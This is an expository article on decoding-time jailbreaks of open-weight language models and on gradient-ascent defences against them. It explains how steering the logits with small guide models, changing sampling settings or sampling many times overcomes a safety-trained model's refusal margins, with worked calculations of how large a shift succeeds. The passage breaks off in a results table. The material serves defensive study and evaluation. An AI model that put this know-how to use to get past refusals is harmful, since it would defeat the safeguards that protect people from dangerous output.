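# Training language models to resist decoding-time jailbreaks: gradient ascent defences and the choice of their objective

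## What a decoding-time jailbreak does, and why safety training is exposed to it

A decoding-time jailbreak makes a safety-trained language model answer harmful requests by interfering with decoding, the step that turns the model's probabilities into words. The attacker changes only the probabilities used to choose the next word, and leaves the prompt and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) alone. Better-known jailbreaks change the prompt, by wrapping the request in a story, a cipher or a string of odd characters, and other attacks retrain the model. The first defence that researchers tested against a strong version of the decoding-time attack was gradient ascent on harmful answers, which is extra training that makes such answers less likely.

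### How a model picks its words

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes one raw score, the logit, for every token in that vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

A program then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the reply ends. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The difference between two logits, $z_a - z_b$, is the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities.

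Users can often adjust how the next token is drawn. The temperature is a number that divides all the logits before the softmax. A high temperature evens out the probabilities, and a low one concentrates them on the most likely tokens. Top-p limits the draw to the fewest most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, and top-k limits it to a chosen number of the most likely tokens.

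After a model has learned language from a large body of text, the developer trains it further, on example replies and on judgements of its own replies, to decline requests for help with crime or violence. This safety training changes the weights so that, after a harmful request, tokens that begin a refusal get higher logits than tokens that begin an answer. The model still generates the refusal token by token, like any other text, with no separate mechanism to enforce it. An attacker must therefore overcome the margin, which is the log-odds of refusing over complying at a given token position.

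### The attack in its general form

At each decoding step the attacker replaces the model's logits:

$$\text{attacked logits} = \text{model logits} + \text{strength} \times \text{shift}$$

The shift is a list of numbers, one for each token, and the strength is the factor that scales the list. The softmax exponentiates the logits, so adding to a token's logit multiplies its probability (before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one). Suppose, for simplicity, that a model can open its reply in only two ways, and refuses with a probability of 99%. The margin between the two logits is then ln 99, or about 4.6. A shift that favours complying by 5 reduces the margin to −0.4 and the chance of refusal to 40%. Shifting by a further 5 reduces the chance of refusal to below half a percent.

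Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, computed the shift from two small guide models, subtracting the log-probabilities of one that refuses harmful requests from those of one that answers them. An attacker can also use a constant bonus or penalty on certain tokens. Changed sampling settings fit the same formula, since dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ is the same as adding $(1/T - 1)$ times the model's own logits, and a cut-off such as top-p is the same as subtracting infinity from the logit of every token it excludes.

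With guide models, the shift fades as the answer grows, because the two small models differ mostly in how they begin. The large model's own predictions then increasingly determine the text. Zhao and colleagues checked whether the large model was merely copying its guide. The attacked Llama-2-70B-Chat's answers scored about 0.16 against the guide's on BLEU, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1, but near 0.79 on a measure of similar meaning, so the two models gave much the same content in different words. The large model's answers were also more harmful. GPT-4 rated their harmfulness at 4.07 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.47 for the guide's own answers. An attacker who already has a harmful small model can therefore get more harmful answers by using it to steer a large one.

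### Who can shift the logits

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published for download, can do this because the logits are computed on their own machine. A customer of a hosted model sends text to the provider's servers and gets text back, and can interfere only as far as the provider exposes the logits or the sampling settings.

Large providers have been exposing fewer decoding controls. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page still lists the older, larger set: a bias that the servers add to the logits of chosen tokens, the log-probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, temperature and top-p. It also warns that newer reasoning models may support fewer of them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and log-probabilities from every request in which the model reasons before it answers.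 Customers can switch reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so they cannot use these three controls at all with those two models. The guide does not list the token bias among the parameters to remove, and it does not cover GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released on November 17.

Anthropic returns an error when a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 changes temperature, top-p or top-k. Claude Sonnet 5 ignores these settings, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, which is written for customers who use the model through OpenRouter. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still seems to accept them, since Anthropic's *Release notes* for November 2026 describe how its text watermark behaves when a request changes them.

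Google, by contrast, at first offered log-probabilities for Gemini models on its cloud platform, as Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. Customers have since reported on Google's developer forum that newer models lack them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reported getting none from the two models in the title but still getting them from Gemini 2.5 Flash. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a customer quoted an error message indicating that the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro also lacked them, and a second customer reported losing them on Gemini 2.5 as well.

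Hiding a model's probabilities hampers the attack. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, note that attacks on logits depend on access to them and may weaken where an interface returns only text. Zhao and colleagues think their attack could work on closed models that reveal some of their logits, but they did not test this. A hosted model can also have safeguards beyond its own refusals. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI runs classifiers that check for cyber and biology misuse as the model writes, and these can pause or block an answer that the model did not refuse. Someone who runs downloaded weights can leave such classifiers out.

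So mainly open-weight models are exposed, and they are not far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An October 2026 estimate in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of findings, puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

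If a model's weights are open, an attacker can also retrain it until it stops refusing, and a defence against shifted logits does not prevent that. But retraining a very large model takes a lot of computing power, while a guide-model attack requires retraining only a small model and running it alongside the target. A defence that held would at least remove the option that needs less computing power.

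### Why refusal rests on a few early tokens

Zhao and colleagues (first posted January 2024, presented at ICML 2025) began by measuring where in an answer safety training makes a difference. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained open-weight model from Meta, and a copy they had trained to answer more than 95% of malicious questions. They gave both models the same question and the same partial answer, then compared the probabilities each model assigned to the next token. The unsafe copy generated the partial answer one token at a time, up to 256 tokens.

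Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With $P_t$ for the safe model's probabilities at position $t$ and $Q_t$ for those of the unsafe copy, it is

$$D_t = \sum_y P_t(y)\,\ln\frac{P_t(y)}{Q_t(y)}.$$

The divergence is zero where the two models agree exactly. It is large where the safe model puts much of its probability on tokens that have almost no probability under the unsafe copy, as one would expect for the opening words of a refusal. Averaged over 500 samples, the divergence was greatest at the first tokens and fell as the answer went on. The larger Llama-2-13B-Chat differed from the unsafe copy more than the 7B model did, which the researchers took as a sign of better resistance.

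They also compared each model's ten most likely tokens, this time over harmful and ordinary questions together. About half of the ten were the same at the start, and more than 60% were the same later.

What gives the first measurement its force is where the partial answer came from. At the later positions the safe model was continuing a harmful answer that it would hardly have begun itself, and its probabilities there were close to those of a model that had lost its refusals. The probability of a whole answer $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to a question $q$ is a product with one factor for each token:

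$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid q, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Safety training makes this product tiny for a harmful answer, but on this evidence it does so mostly through the first few factors. If an attacker raises those, the remaining tokens follow with roughly the model's ordinary probabilities. The attack is also easier because many of the tokens that the unsafe copy favours are already near the top of the safe model's list, so the attacker only has to reorder them. One direct response to this weakness is to train the model to refuse even after a harmful beginning.

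Part of the fall in divergence probably has nothing to do with safety. Any two related models tend to agree more once a long shared text has narrowed down what can come next, and the unsafe copy descends directly from the safe model. Refusal also depends on more than a single token. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2023), who forced Llama 2 to open with a word of agreement and got a harmful answer only 33% of the time. They add that large models may still refuse after a longer opening written to fit the request. A shift that acts over several positions therefore works better than a forced opening. The main finding still looks sound, and Lin and colleagues (2023) and Qi and colleagues (2024), whom the paper also cites, reported similar patterns.

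### How well the attack worked

Jailbreaks are usually measured by their attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the attacked model is judged to have fulfilled. The judge may be a person, another model or just a list of phrases. Zhao and colleagues used a list, counting an attack as successful if the reply contained none of its stock rejection phrases. By that count, their guide-model attack raised the ASR on Llama-2-13B-Chat from 1.3% to 99.4% on AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful instructions.

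A phrase list is a crude measure of success because it counts any reply that doesn't sound like a refusal, even a rambling or useless one. In the same experiments, an attack on Llama-2-70B-Chat that only searched for the most favourable top-k setting reached an ASR of 61.9%, but GPT-4 rated the replies at 1.13 on its five-point scale, barely above the 1.00 for the model without an attack. Replies from the guide-model attack averaged 4.07 on the same model, so that attack does not have this problem.

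How much the ASR shows about an attack also depends on the model's ASR without it. The paper reports rates above 99% on five models, but without any attack Vicuna-13B already stood at 85.0% on AdvBench, InternLM-20B at 92.1% and Baichuan2-13B at 67.7%. As measured by the phrase list, these three models refused relatively little to begin with. Most of the evidence for the attack's effect therefore comes from the two Llama 2 models, which refused nearly everything without it.

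The newest model in the paper is Llama 3 70B, on which the attack reached an ASR of over 95% on the 100 questions in MaliciousInstruct. The attack is therefore not limited to Llama 2, but Llama 3 dates from 2024 and is well behind the open-weight models that Epoch AI now compares with the closed frontier. Both Llama generations also start their answer immediately, whereas many current models write out a chain of reasoning first. Those models might settle on refusing during the reasoning rather than in the opening words of the answer, and the divergence measurements on Llama 2 can't show whether they do.

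## Gradient ascent on harmful answers: the update and its first test

If safety training protects a model mainly through its first few tokens, an obvious remedy is to train the model further against harmful answers, so that an attacker has a larger margin to overcome. Zhao and colleagues tried this in the paper that presents the guide-model attack. Their method, gradient ascent, comes from research on unlearning, which means removing something from a trained model without retraining it from scratch.

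### From private data to harmful answers

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, used gradient ascent to make language models forget private data. Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word, including names and addresses, and retraining a model after every deletion request would be far too expensive. Jang and colleagues chose 200-token passages that are fairly easy to extract and reversed the usual training objective on them, using GPT-Neo models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. They counted a passage as forgotten once it was no easier to extract than text the model had never seen. The larger models reached that point with little or no loss of general ability, measured on nine language benchmarks and four dialogue tasks. However, forgetting many passages at once damaged the models,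 and forgetting them in small groups, one after another, worked better.

Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, applied the method to harmful answers, which are a harder target. A model that no longer produces a home address has forgotten it for practical purposes, because the address has one correct form, but a harmful answer can be worded in countless ways. Yao and colleagues had only examples of bad answers, so they did not try to teach refusals and counted blank or nonsensical replies as successes. A further training term kept replies to ordinary questions close to those of the original model. On Llama 2 7B, the share of harmful replies fell from 54% to 2% on the training prompts and from 51.5% to 1% on similar, unseen prompts. Nobody interfered with decoding in these tests, so the results apply only to ordinary use.

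### Which way the signs run

The loss on a harmful answer $y$ to a question $q$ is the answer's negative log-probability, added up token by token:

$$L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \ln P_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t}).$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the answer before position $t$. A high loss means the model is unlikely to produce the answer. The sum leaves out the question's tokens because Yao and colleagues found that training on the answer alone was much more effective.

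Ordinary training is gradient descent, which moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient ascent takes the step in the opposite direction. With $\eta$ for the size of the step,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{harm}} \;=\; \theta - \eta\,\nabla\left(-L_{\text{harm}}\right).$$

Gradient ascent on the loss changes the weights in the same way as gradient descent on the negated loss, and papers use both forms. Jang and colleagues maximise the ordinary loss. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) minimises the log-probability, which is the negated loss. Yao and colleagues use both forms in one paper, first adding the gradient of the loss and later subtracting the gradient of its negative. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the loss as it is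 and makes the learning rate negative, which gives the same update.

The phrase "gradient ascent on a safety objective" is therefore ambiguous unless the objective is specified. Ascent makes refusals rarer, which is what an attacker wants, if the objective is the refusal loss (the negative log-probability of a refusal), but more common if the objective is the log-probability itself. A defence has to raise the loss on harmful answers, lower the refusal loss, and lower any harmfulness score, such as GPT-4's rating from 1 to 5. "Gradient ascent on harmful answers" always refers to the loss, so it makes those answers less likely.

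### One step, worked out on the logits

The effect of a step is easiest to see at a single token position, if the step acts on the logits directly. Call the harmful token $h$. Its loss is

$$-\ln p_h = -z_h + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The first term contributes $-1$ to the slope for the harmful token's own logit and nothing for any other. The second term contributes $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$ for each token $i$, which is just that token's probability $p_i$. Let $p$ be the list of all the probabilities and $e_h$ a list with 1 at the harmful token and 0 everywhere else. The gradient is then $p - e_h$, and a step of ascent is

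$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,(p - e_h).$$

The harmful token's logit falls by $\eta(1 - p_h)$, while every other logit rises by $\eta$ times its token's current probability. A refusal therefore gains only to the extent that it is already likely, because the update does not specifically favour refusing.

How much this helps depends on the position in the reply. The table shows two invented cases with $\eta = 1$ and a vocabulary of three tokens. In the first, a safety-trained model is about to begin its reply. In the second, the reply already contains a harmful prefix and the model has two harmful ways to continue, but the training example contains only the likelier one.

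| Position | Token | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | Refusal | 0.90 | +0.90 | 0.977 |
| First token | Harmful (in the training example) | 0.08 | −0.92 | 0.014 |
| First token | Other | 0.02 | +0.02 | 0.009 |
| After a harmful prefix | Refusal | 0.02 | +0.02 | 0.022 |
| After a harmful prefix | Harmful (in the training example) | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.884 |
| After a harmful prefix | Second harmful wording | 0.08 | +0.08 | 0.094 |

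At the first token, the update widens the margin between refusing and complying from 2.42 to 4.24, and the harmful token's probability falls by more than four fifths. The unrelated third token's logit rises slightly, but its probability also falls because the refusal token's logit rises much more. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the "squeezing effect". Gradient ascent moves probability from less likely tokens to the most likely one, and the effect is stronger the rarer the penalised token already is. In a safety-trained model, the most likely first token begins a refusal, so the squeezing helps the defender.

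After a harmful prefix, the update works against the defender. The probability of the penalised wording falls by about 0.016, of which 0.014 goes to the second harmful wording and only 0.002 to the refusal. The refusal also becomes less likely relative to the second wording, because its logit rises by 0.02 while the second wording's rises by 0.08.

Repeating the step makes this worse. After ten steps, the probabilities are about 0.011 for refusing, 0.009 for the penalised wording and 0.980 for the second harmful wording. The model is now less likely to refuse than it was at the start, even though the loss on the training example has risen as intended, from 0.1 to 4.7.

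*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) gives a simpler estimate of where the probability ends up. It assumes that the other tokens keep their proportions to one another, so the runner-up's final probability is its old probability divided by the total old probability of all tokens except the penalised one. Here that gives 0.08/0.10, or 80%. This approximation is somewhat low in this case, because the runner-up's logit also gets a larger boost than that of any other remaining token.

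The table also shows that plain ascent lowers the penalised token's logit most where the model was unlikely to write that token anyway. The logit falls by 0.92 at the first position, where the token was rare, and by only 0.10 after the prefix, where it was almost certain. The update doesn't shrink as the token becomes rarer still, which is one reason why longer training can wreck a model, a failure that *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) calls catastrophic collapse.

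Adding the second wording to the training data would help suppress that wording, but an open-ended answer has more paraphrases than any dataset can list. Li and colleagues propose adding the model's own most probable answers to the training set and suppressing those too, so that the probability has fewer harmful answers to shift to.

### What happens in real models

Real training changes weights, and a weight affects the logits at every position of every reply. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out a formula, from earlier work by Ren and Sutherland, for how one descent step on a training prompt $x$ changes the log-probabilities of the first token after another prompt $x'$. For small steps it is

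$$\Delta \ln p(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x', x)\, G(x).$$

The last factor, $G$, is the gradient $p - e_h$ from above (for ascent the minus sign in front becomes a plus). $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. The new factor, $K$, measures how much a weight change that alters the logits after $x$ also alters them after $x'$. It is large when the model processes the two prompts similarly. This is how training on a couple of hundred harmful questions can affect the model's answers to harmful questions outside the training set. Its answers to harmless questions that resemble them can also pick up some of the same change.

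The three-token cases are simplified, and their step size doesn't correspond to any real learning rate, but the direction of the effect does show up in practice. Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B to forget facts about fictitious authors, using NPO, a gentler variant of gradient ascent. When asked which language one author usually writes in, the model still replied that she mainly writes in English, even though training had cut the probability of the original answer from 0.98 to 0.06. Plain gradient ascent failed differently on another question, where the model just repeated a single word.

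*ReLearn* (2025) connects the two failures. In Llama 2, suppressing the most likely token first promoted the runner-up, which could be just as sensitive. With further suppression, the new top tokens also became less likely, and the probability scattered over random tokens. In Gemma, which started with nearly all its probability on one token, the probability scattered straight away. The calculation above reproduces only the first stage. It has three tokens and no shared weights, so it shows where the first steps lead but not the state of a model after a thousand steps.

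For the same reason, the training loss is a poor measure of success. Yao and colleagues saw this with OPT-1.3B, a small model without safety training. After about 200 batches of plain ascent, the loss on the harmful answers had passed 60, but the model still gave harmful answers to harmful prompts. It stopped only after about 1,000 batches, and by then its replies to those prompts were only whitespace, and it answered many ordinary questions with nonsense.

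*Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) provides more recent support from a different field. It compared several unlearning methods on small networks that classify handwritten digits. Even when the methods reached the same loss on the data to forget, the resulting networks behaved very differently from one another, and they also differed from a reference network retrained on only the remaining data. Digit classifiers are very different from chatbots, but the same reasoning applies. A high loss on particular answers shows that those answers have become unlikely, but not what has become likely instead. A defender needs to know that too, and can only find out by attacking the trained model and reading its replies.

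### The test on Llama 2

In the jailbreaking paper, Xuandong Zhao and his co-authors ran 100 steps of gradient ascent on Llama-2-13B-Chat, using 200 pairs of harmful questions and answers. They then repeated their attacks on the resulting model, using the harmful requests in AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct. Three of the attacks search for the temperature, top-k or top-p setting under which the model answers most harmfully, and the fourth is the guide-model attack.

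The defence reduced the ASR by 20% to 40% against changed sampling settings, but by only 5% to 10% against the guide-model attack, because a large shift in the logits can outweigh a modest gain in margin.

These figures are differences between two success rates, so they are in percentage points. (The paper defines the decrease as the new rate minus the old one, which would make every drop negative, but its text reports the drops as positive numbers.) Elsewhere in the paper, the guide-model attack succeeded on about 99% of requests to the undefended model, and the searches over sampling settings succeeded on 90% to 96%. If the defence test started from the same rates, the guide-model attack still succeeded on between 89% and 94% of requests afterwards, and the searches on somewhere between 50% and 76%.

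The introduction could lead readers to overestimate how well the defence works against the guide-model attack. Zhao and colleagues write that the defence "could reduce the attack success rate by 20%" directly after describing how well that attack works, without separating the two kinds of attack. Twenty points is the smallest drop for changed sampling settings and at least twice the drop for the guide-model attack. They also end the defence section by saying that the method prevents potential misuse, which is hard to reconcile with an attack that still works about nine times in ten. They are more careful in the abstract, where they present the defence as "an initial attempt" and add that better ones remain difficult to build.

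The update appears to do little harm to the model's other abilities. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 32.22% to 31.46% when the prompt contained one worked example, and from 35.03% to 34.95% when it contained three. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell by 0.04. The paper gives no unit for this figure, so the drop could be four percentage points if the scale runs from 0 to 1, or a negligible 0.04 points if the figure is a percentage like the GSM8K results.

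Neither benchmark measures over-refusal, the side effect that the logit calculation suggests. At the first token, gradient ascent moves probability to whichever token is already most likely. This effect may carry over to borderline but harmless questions, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and make the model more likely to refuse them. A test of this defence should include such questions alongside the mathematics problems.

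The researchers counted successes with a phrase list, which may have overstated how often attacks on the defended model succeeded. The list seems reliable for the undefended model, since human raters agreed with it on all 100 replies they checked from the attacked Llama-2-13B-Chat. But those replies were fluent, whereas gradient ascent can turn answers into gibberish, as it did for Yao and colleagues, and the list would count gibberish as a successful attack. Some of the remaining 89% to 94% may therefore have been harmless. The size of this error is unknown because the defence section reports only changes in ASR for the defended model, without the harmfulness ratings that accompany the attack results.

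The source of the training data probably also made the defence look more effective than it was. The 200 training pairs and the 100 examples that turned the small guide model harmful came from the same collection of harmful questions and answers, by Yang and colleagues (2023). The defence therefore lowered the probability of much the same sort of answer that the guide was steering towards. An attacker who trained a guide on other material might have succeeded more often. The test requests did not overlap with the guide's training examples.

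It is hard to judge how far the result extends to other versions of the defence. The experiment covers one model and one length of training, and Zhao and colleagues don't report the learning rate or the batch size, which together determine how far 100 steps move the logits. Yao and colleagues, working with a much smaller model that had never learned to refuse, needed roughly ten times as many batches before harmful replies stopped. Zhao and colleagues might have got more protection from more steps, but those steps would also have brought their model closer to the nonsense that Yao and colleagues got.

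Finally, the defence is not adaptive. Zhao and colleagues trained the model once, on a fixed set of prewritten answers, and then left the weights unchanged. The training did not include a shifted decoding step or any answers that the guide-model attack had drawn out of the model itself. The defended model's margins are therefore fixed once training ends, but an attacker can still choose a stronger shift or train a new guide.

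## How large a shift in the logits a defended model withstands

Simple arithmetic gives the size of the shift that overcomes a defended model's margins. At token position $t$, let $R$ be the set of tokens that lead to a refusal and $C$ the set of tokens that lead to a harmful answer. The margin is

$$m_t = \ln\frac{\sum_{i\in R} p_i}{\sum_{i\in C} p_i}.$$

Suppose every token belongs to one of these two sets. If the attacker raises the log-odds of complying by $s_t$, the margin falls to $m_t - s_t$, and

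$$P(\text{comply at } t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,m_t - s_t}}.$$

The margin and the shift are both measured in logits, so a defence that widens the margin by 2 offsets a shift of 2, but only at the positions where it widens the margin.

If a model complies with a harmful request 1% of the time, a margin of 4.6, a shift of 8 raises compliance to 97%. If a defence first cuts compliance in ordinary use to 0.1%, the same shift raises it to 75%. If the defence cuts it to 0.001%, the shift raises it to only 3%. To stay at 1% under this shift, the model would have to comply only about once in 295,000 replies without it. An attacker can still bring the model at 0.001% up to 97% by increasing the shift to about 15, though this makes its replies somewhat less fluent.

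The margin depends on the combined probability of all complying tokens, so suppressing a single wording has little effect. If two wordings share the original 1% equally and training removes one of them, compliance falls to 0.5%, but a logit shift of 8 still raises it to 94%.

To get a whole harmful answer, the attacker has to get past every position where the model might still refuse. The chance of doing so is the product of the chances at each position:

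$$P(\text{no refusal}) = \prod_t \frac{1}{1+e^{\,m_t - s_t}}.$$

Suppose a model can refuse at any of ten positions and has a 1% chance of complying at each. A logit shift of 8 towards compliance at all ten positions would succeed 72% of the time. If the chance of complying were 0.1% at each position, the same shift would succeed only 6% of the time. Reducing the chance of compliance tenfold at all ten positions thus protects almost as well as reducing it a thousandfold at the first token alone.

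Llama 2 seems to have little margin once it has started a harmful answer. But a guide model also shifts the logits less by then, so even modest margins at later positions could stop the attack.

### Asking again instead of shifting the logits

An attacker who can't change the logits can still send the same request many times. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1% chance per try, which becomes about 60% over 90 tries. The table compares 50 tries with a single try under a shift of 8.

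| Compliance without an attack | Margin | One try with a shift of 8 | At least one success in 50 ordinary tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 97% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 75% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 23% | 0.5% |
| 0.001% | 11.5 | 3% | 0.05% |

Cutting compliance from 1% to 0.1% protects much more against repeated tries than against a shift in the logits. Over 50 tries, the attacker's chance of success falls from 39% to 5%, and getting back to 39% takes about 500 tries. An attacker who shifts the logits only has to add 2.3 to the shift, and still runs the model once.

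Safety-trained models still give harmful answers, but rarely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 sampled replies per request, at least one reply was harmful for 74.0% of the requests to Llama and 63.9% of the requests to Qwen. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A greedy test shows little about the size of a margin, because at any one position the model chooses refusal whether complying has a probability of 40% or 0.001%.

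The calculation with a single $p$ is too simple for a whole set of requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each request its own probability $p_i$, so that one try at each of $n$ requests produces at least one harmful answer with probability

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) likewise treats the success probability as unknown. Variation in this probability across requests matters for judging a defence. Suppose one request in ten succeeds 10% of the time and the others never do. The average is 1%, but 50 tries at each request break only about 10% of them, compared with 39% if every request succeeded 1% of the time. Cutting the success probability per try tenfold then lowers that 10% to 4%, a smaller relative gain than in the table.

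Gradient ascent lowered the ASR by 20 to 40 points against changed sampling settings but by only 5 to 10 against a guide model. The difference between repeating attempts and shifting the logits may explain this gap, though Zhao and colleagues neither propose nor test this hypothesis. A search over sampling settings works partly by repeating the attempt. In their comparison, attacks of this kind need on the order of ten runs of the model, while the guide-model attack needs one. A higher temperature also divides the margin without reversing it, so with only two possible openings, it can bring the chance of complying close to 50% but never above it.

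The effect could be large enough, as a hypothetical example shows. If the attacker halves the logits and tries ten times, cutting ordinary compliance from 1% to 0.1% lowers the chance of at least one success from 62% to 27%. For a single try with a shift of 9, the same cut lowers the chance of success from 99% to 89%.

The same explanation fits a result on system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Zhao and colleagues note that the researchers who introduced the attack on sampling settings reported no successes when the system prompt was present. The guide-model attack that Zhao and colleagues developed still succeeded on 96.5% to 100% of requests with a system prompt. We would expect both results if the system prompt widens the margin somewhat.

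The phrase list could also explain part of the drop of 20 to 40 points. Nguyen and colleagues drew 100 replies from Llama 2 7B for each of 50 harmful requests, without a jailbreak. Keyword matching counted at least one success for every request. The share of requests with a success was 50% when a language model scored the replies for specific and convincing help, and about 42% in an informal reading by hand. Some of the replies that contained no refusal were incoherent. Part of the drop could therefore come from rambling replies that became refusals, in which case the defence prevented fewer harmful answers than the drop implies.

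### Measuring the margin

A developer who wants to train a model towards a wider margin needs a measure that changes smoothly with the weights. The ASR does not, because it counts yes-or-no verdicts and so provides no gradient. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, use a difference between two logits at the start of the reply instead:

$$S = z_{\text{refuse}} - z_{\text{comply}},$$

where one token typically opens a refusal and the other typically opens a harmful answer. This is the margin reduced to one token on each side. They use it to protect a model during fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's data. For each training example, they estimate from the gradients whether a step on it would lower $S$, and they remove the examples that would lower it most.

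The score $S$ tracked the loss of safety well as Hu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on harmful examples. It began to fall when the ASR began to rise. The complying token became the usual opening within 10 to 15 steps in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and within 20 to 25 in Llama 2. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 ordinary and 100 harmful examples raised its ASR from 4% to 98%, but when they filtered the data first, the ASR was 1%.

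Some of the agreement between $S$ and the ASR arises because Hu and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the response lacked refusal phrases, and a model that stops opening with its usual refusal token will produce fewer of those. To check whether the score depends on the exact opening, they rewrote the harmful examples to begin with the token that normally opens a refusal. The complying token's logit still rose during training, and the filter held the ASR to 7%, compared with 100% without it, so the score seems to reflect more than one choice of word. But these are fine-tuning experiments, so they don't show whether $S$ predicts how large a shift the model withstands while decoding.

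Measuring only at the first token also misses a lot. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) tracked a similar difference through the whole reply, using four open-weight models, three kinds of prompt-based jailbreak and 720 harmful replies. They measured how well it separated successful attacks from failed ones using the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure (0.5 for guessing). The difference before the first token had an AUC of 0.680, below the 0.748 of a plain keyword check, but averaged over the first five tokens it reached 0.771.

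One reason is that refusals can come late. In 40.0% of the failed jailbreaks, but only 7.7% of the successful ones, the logits favoured complying before the first token but favoured refusing on average over the reply. The results also varied widely between models. For one attack on Qwen2.5-7B, the logit-based measures were all close to chance, with AUCs from 0.511 to 0.550.

The values can't be read as log-odds either, because Park and colleagues average the raw logits over fixed lists of English words, whereas the margin adds up the probabilities of all refusing tokens and of all complying tokens. Before the first token, their average favoured complying in all twelve combinations of model and attack, including two in which only 5% of attacks succeeded. A score of zero therefore doesn't mean that a model is equally likely to refuse and comply, and a developer has to calibrate the scale for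 each model. Park and colleagues also don't consider attacks on the logits themselves.

Another option is to compare whole answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses the average log-probability of bad answers minus that of good answers of the same length. It uses this instead of a judge's scores partly because it can be differentiated and partly because the judge's scores clustered on about ten values. The two averages should be checked separately, because gradient ascent could make refusals rarer and harmful answers rarer still, which would widen the difference even as the model drifted towards nonsense. A total over the whole answer can also hide where the protection lies, since a very unlikely first token can produce a wide gap while the later tokens remain as easy to reach as before. The margin at each position, including positions after a harmful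 prefix, is a more useful measure of a defence against shifted logits.

Checking very small probabilities by ordinary sampling is expensive, because a model that complies once in 100,000 replies will usually show nothing in 10,000. Angell and colleagues therefore sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correct for the difference. If $q$ is the unsafe version's probability for an answer $x$, $p$ is the original model's and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, their estimate from $k$ answers is

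$$\hat{P}(\text{harm}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Five hundred samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. In the same study, harmless-looking changes in the wording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For rare answers, each tenfold change in probability shifts the log-odds by about 2.3, so a defence needs to be tested on many wordings of the same request.

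### What the strong model adds to the guide

Even if the large model had an unlimited margin, the attacker would still have the guide model. If the guide has already learned the answer, the attacker can get it without the large model. The following results from Zhao and colleagues show how much the attacker gained by steering a Llama 2 chat model. A separate model trained to rate answers produced the harm score.

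| Benchmark | Measure | Guide alone (7B) | Guide and 13B model | Guide and 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | ASR | 96.5% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
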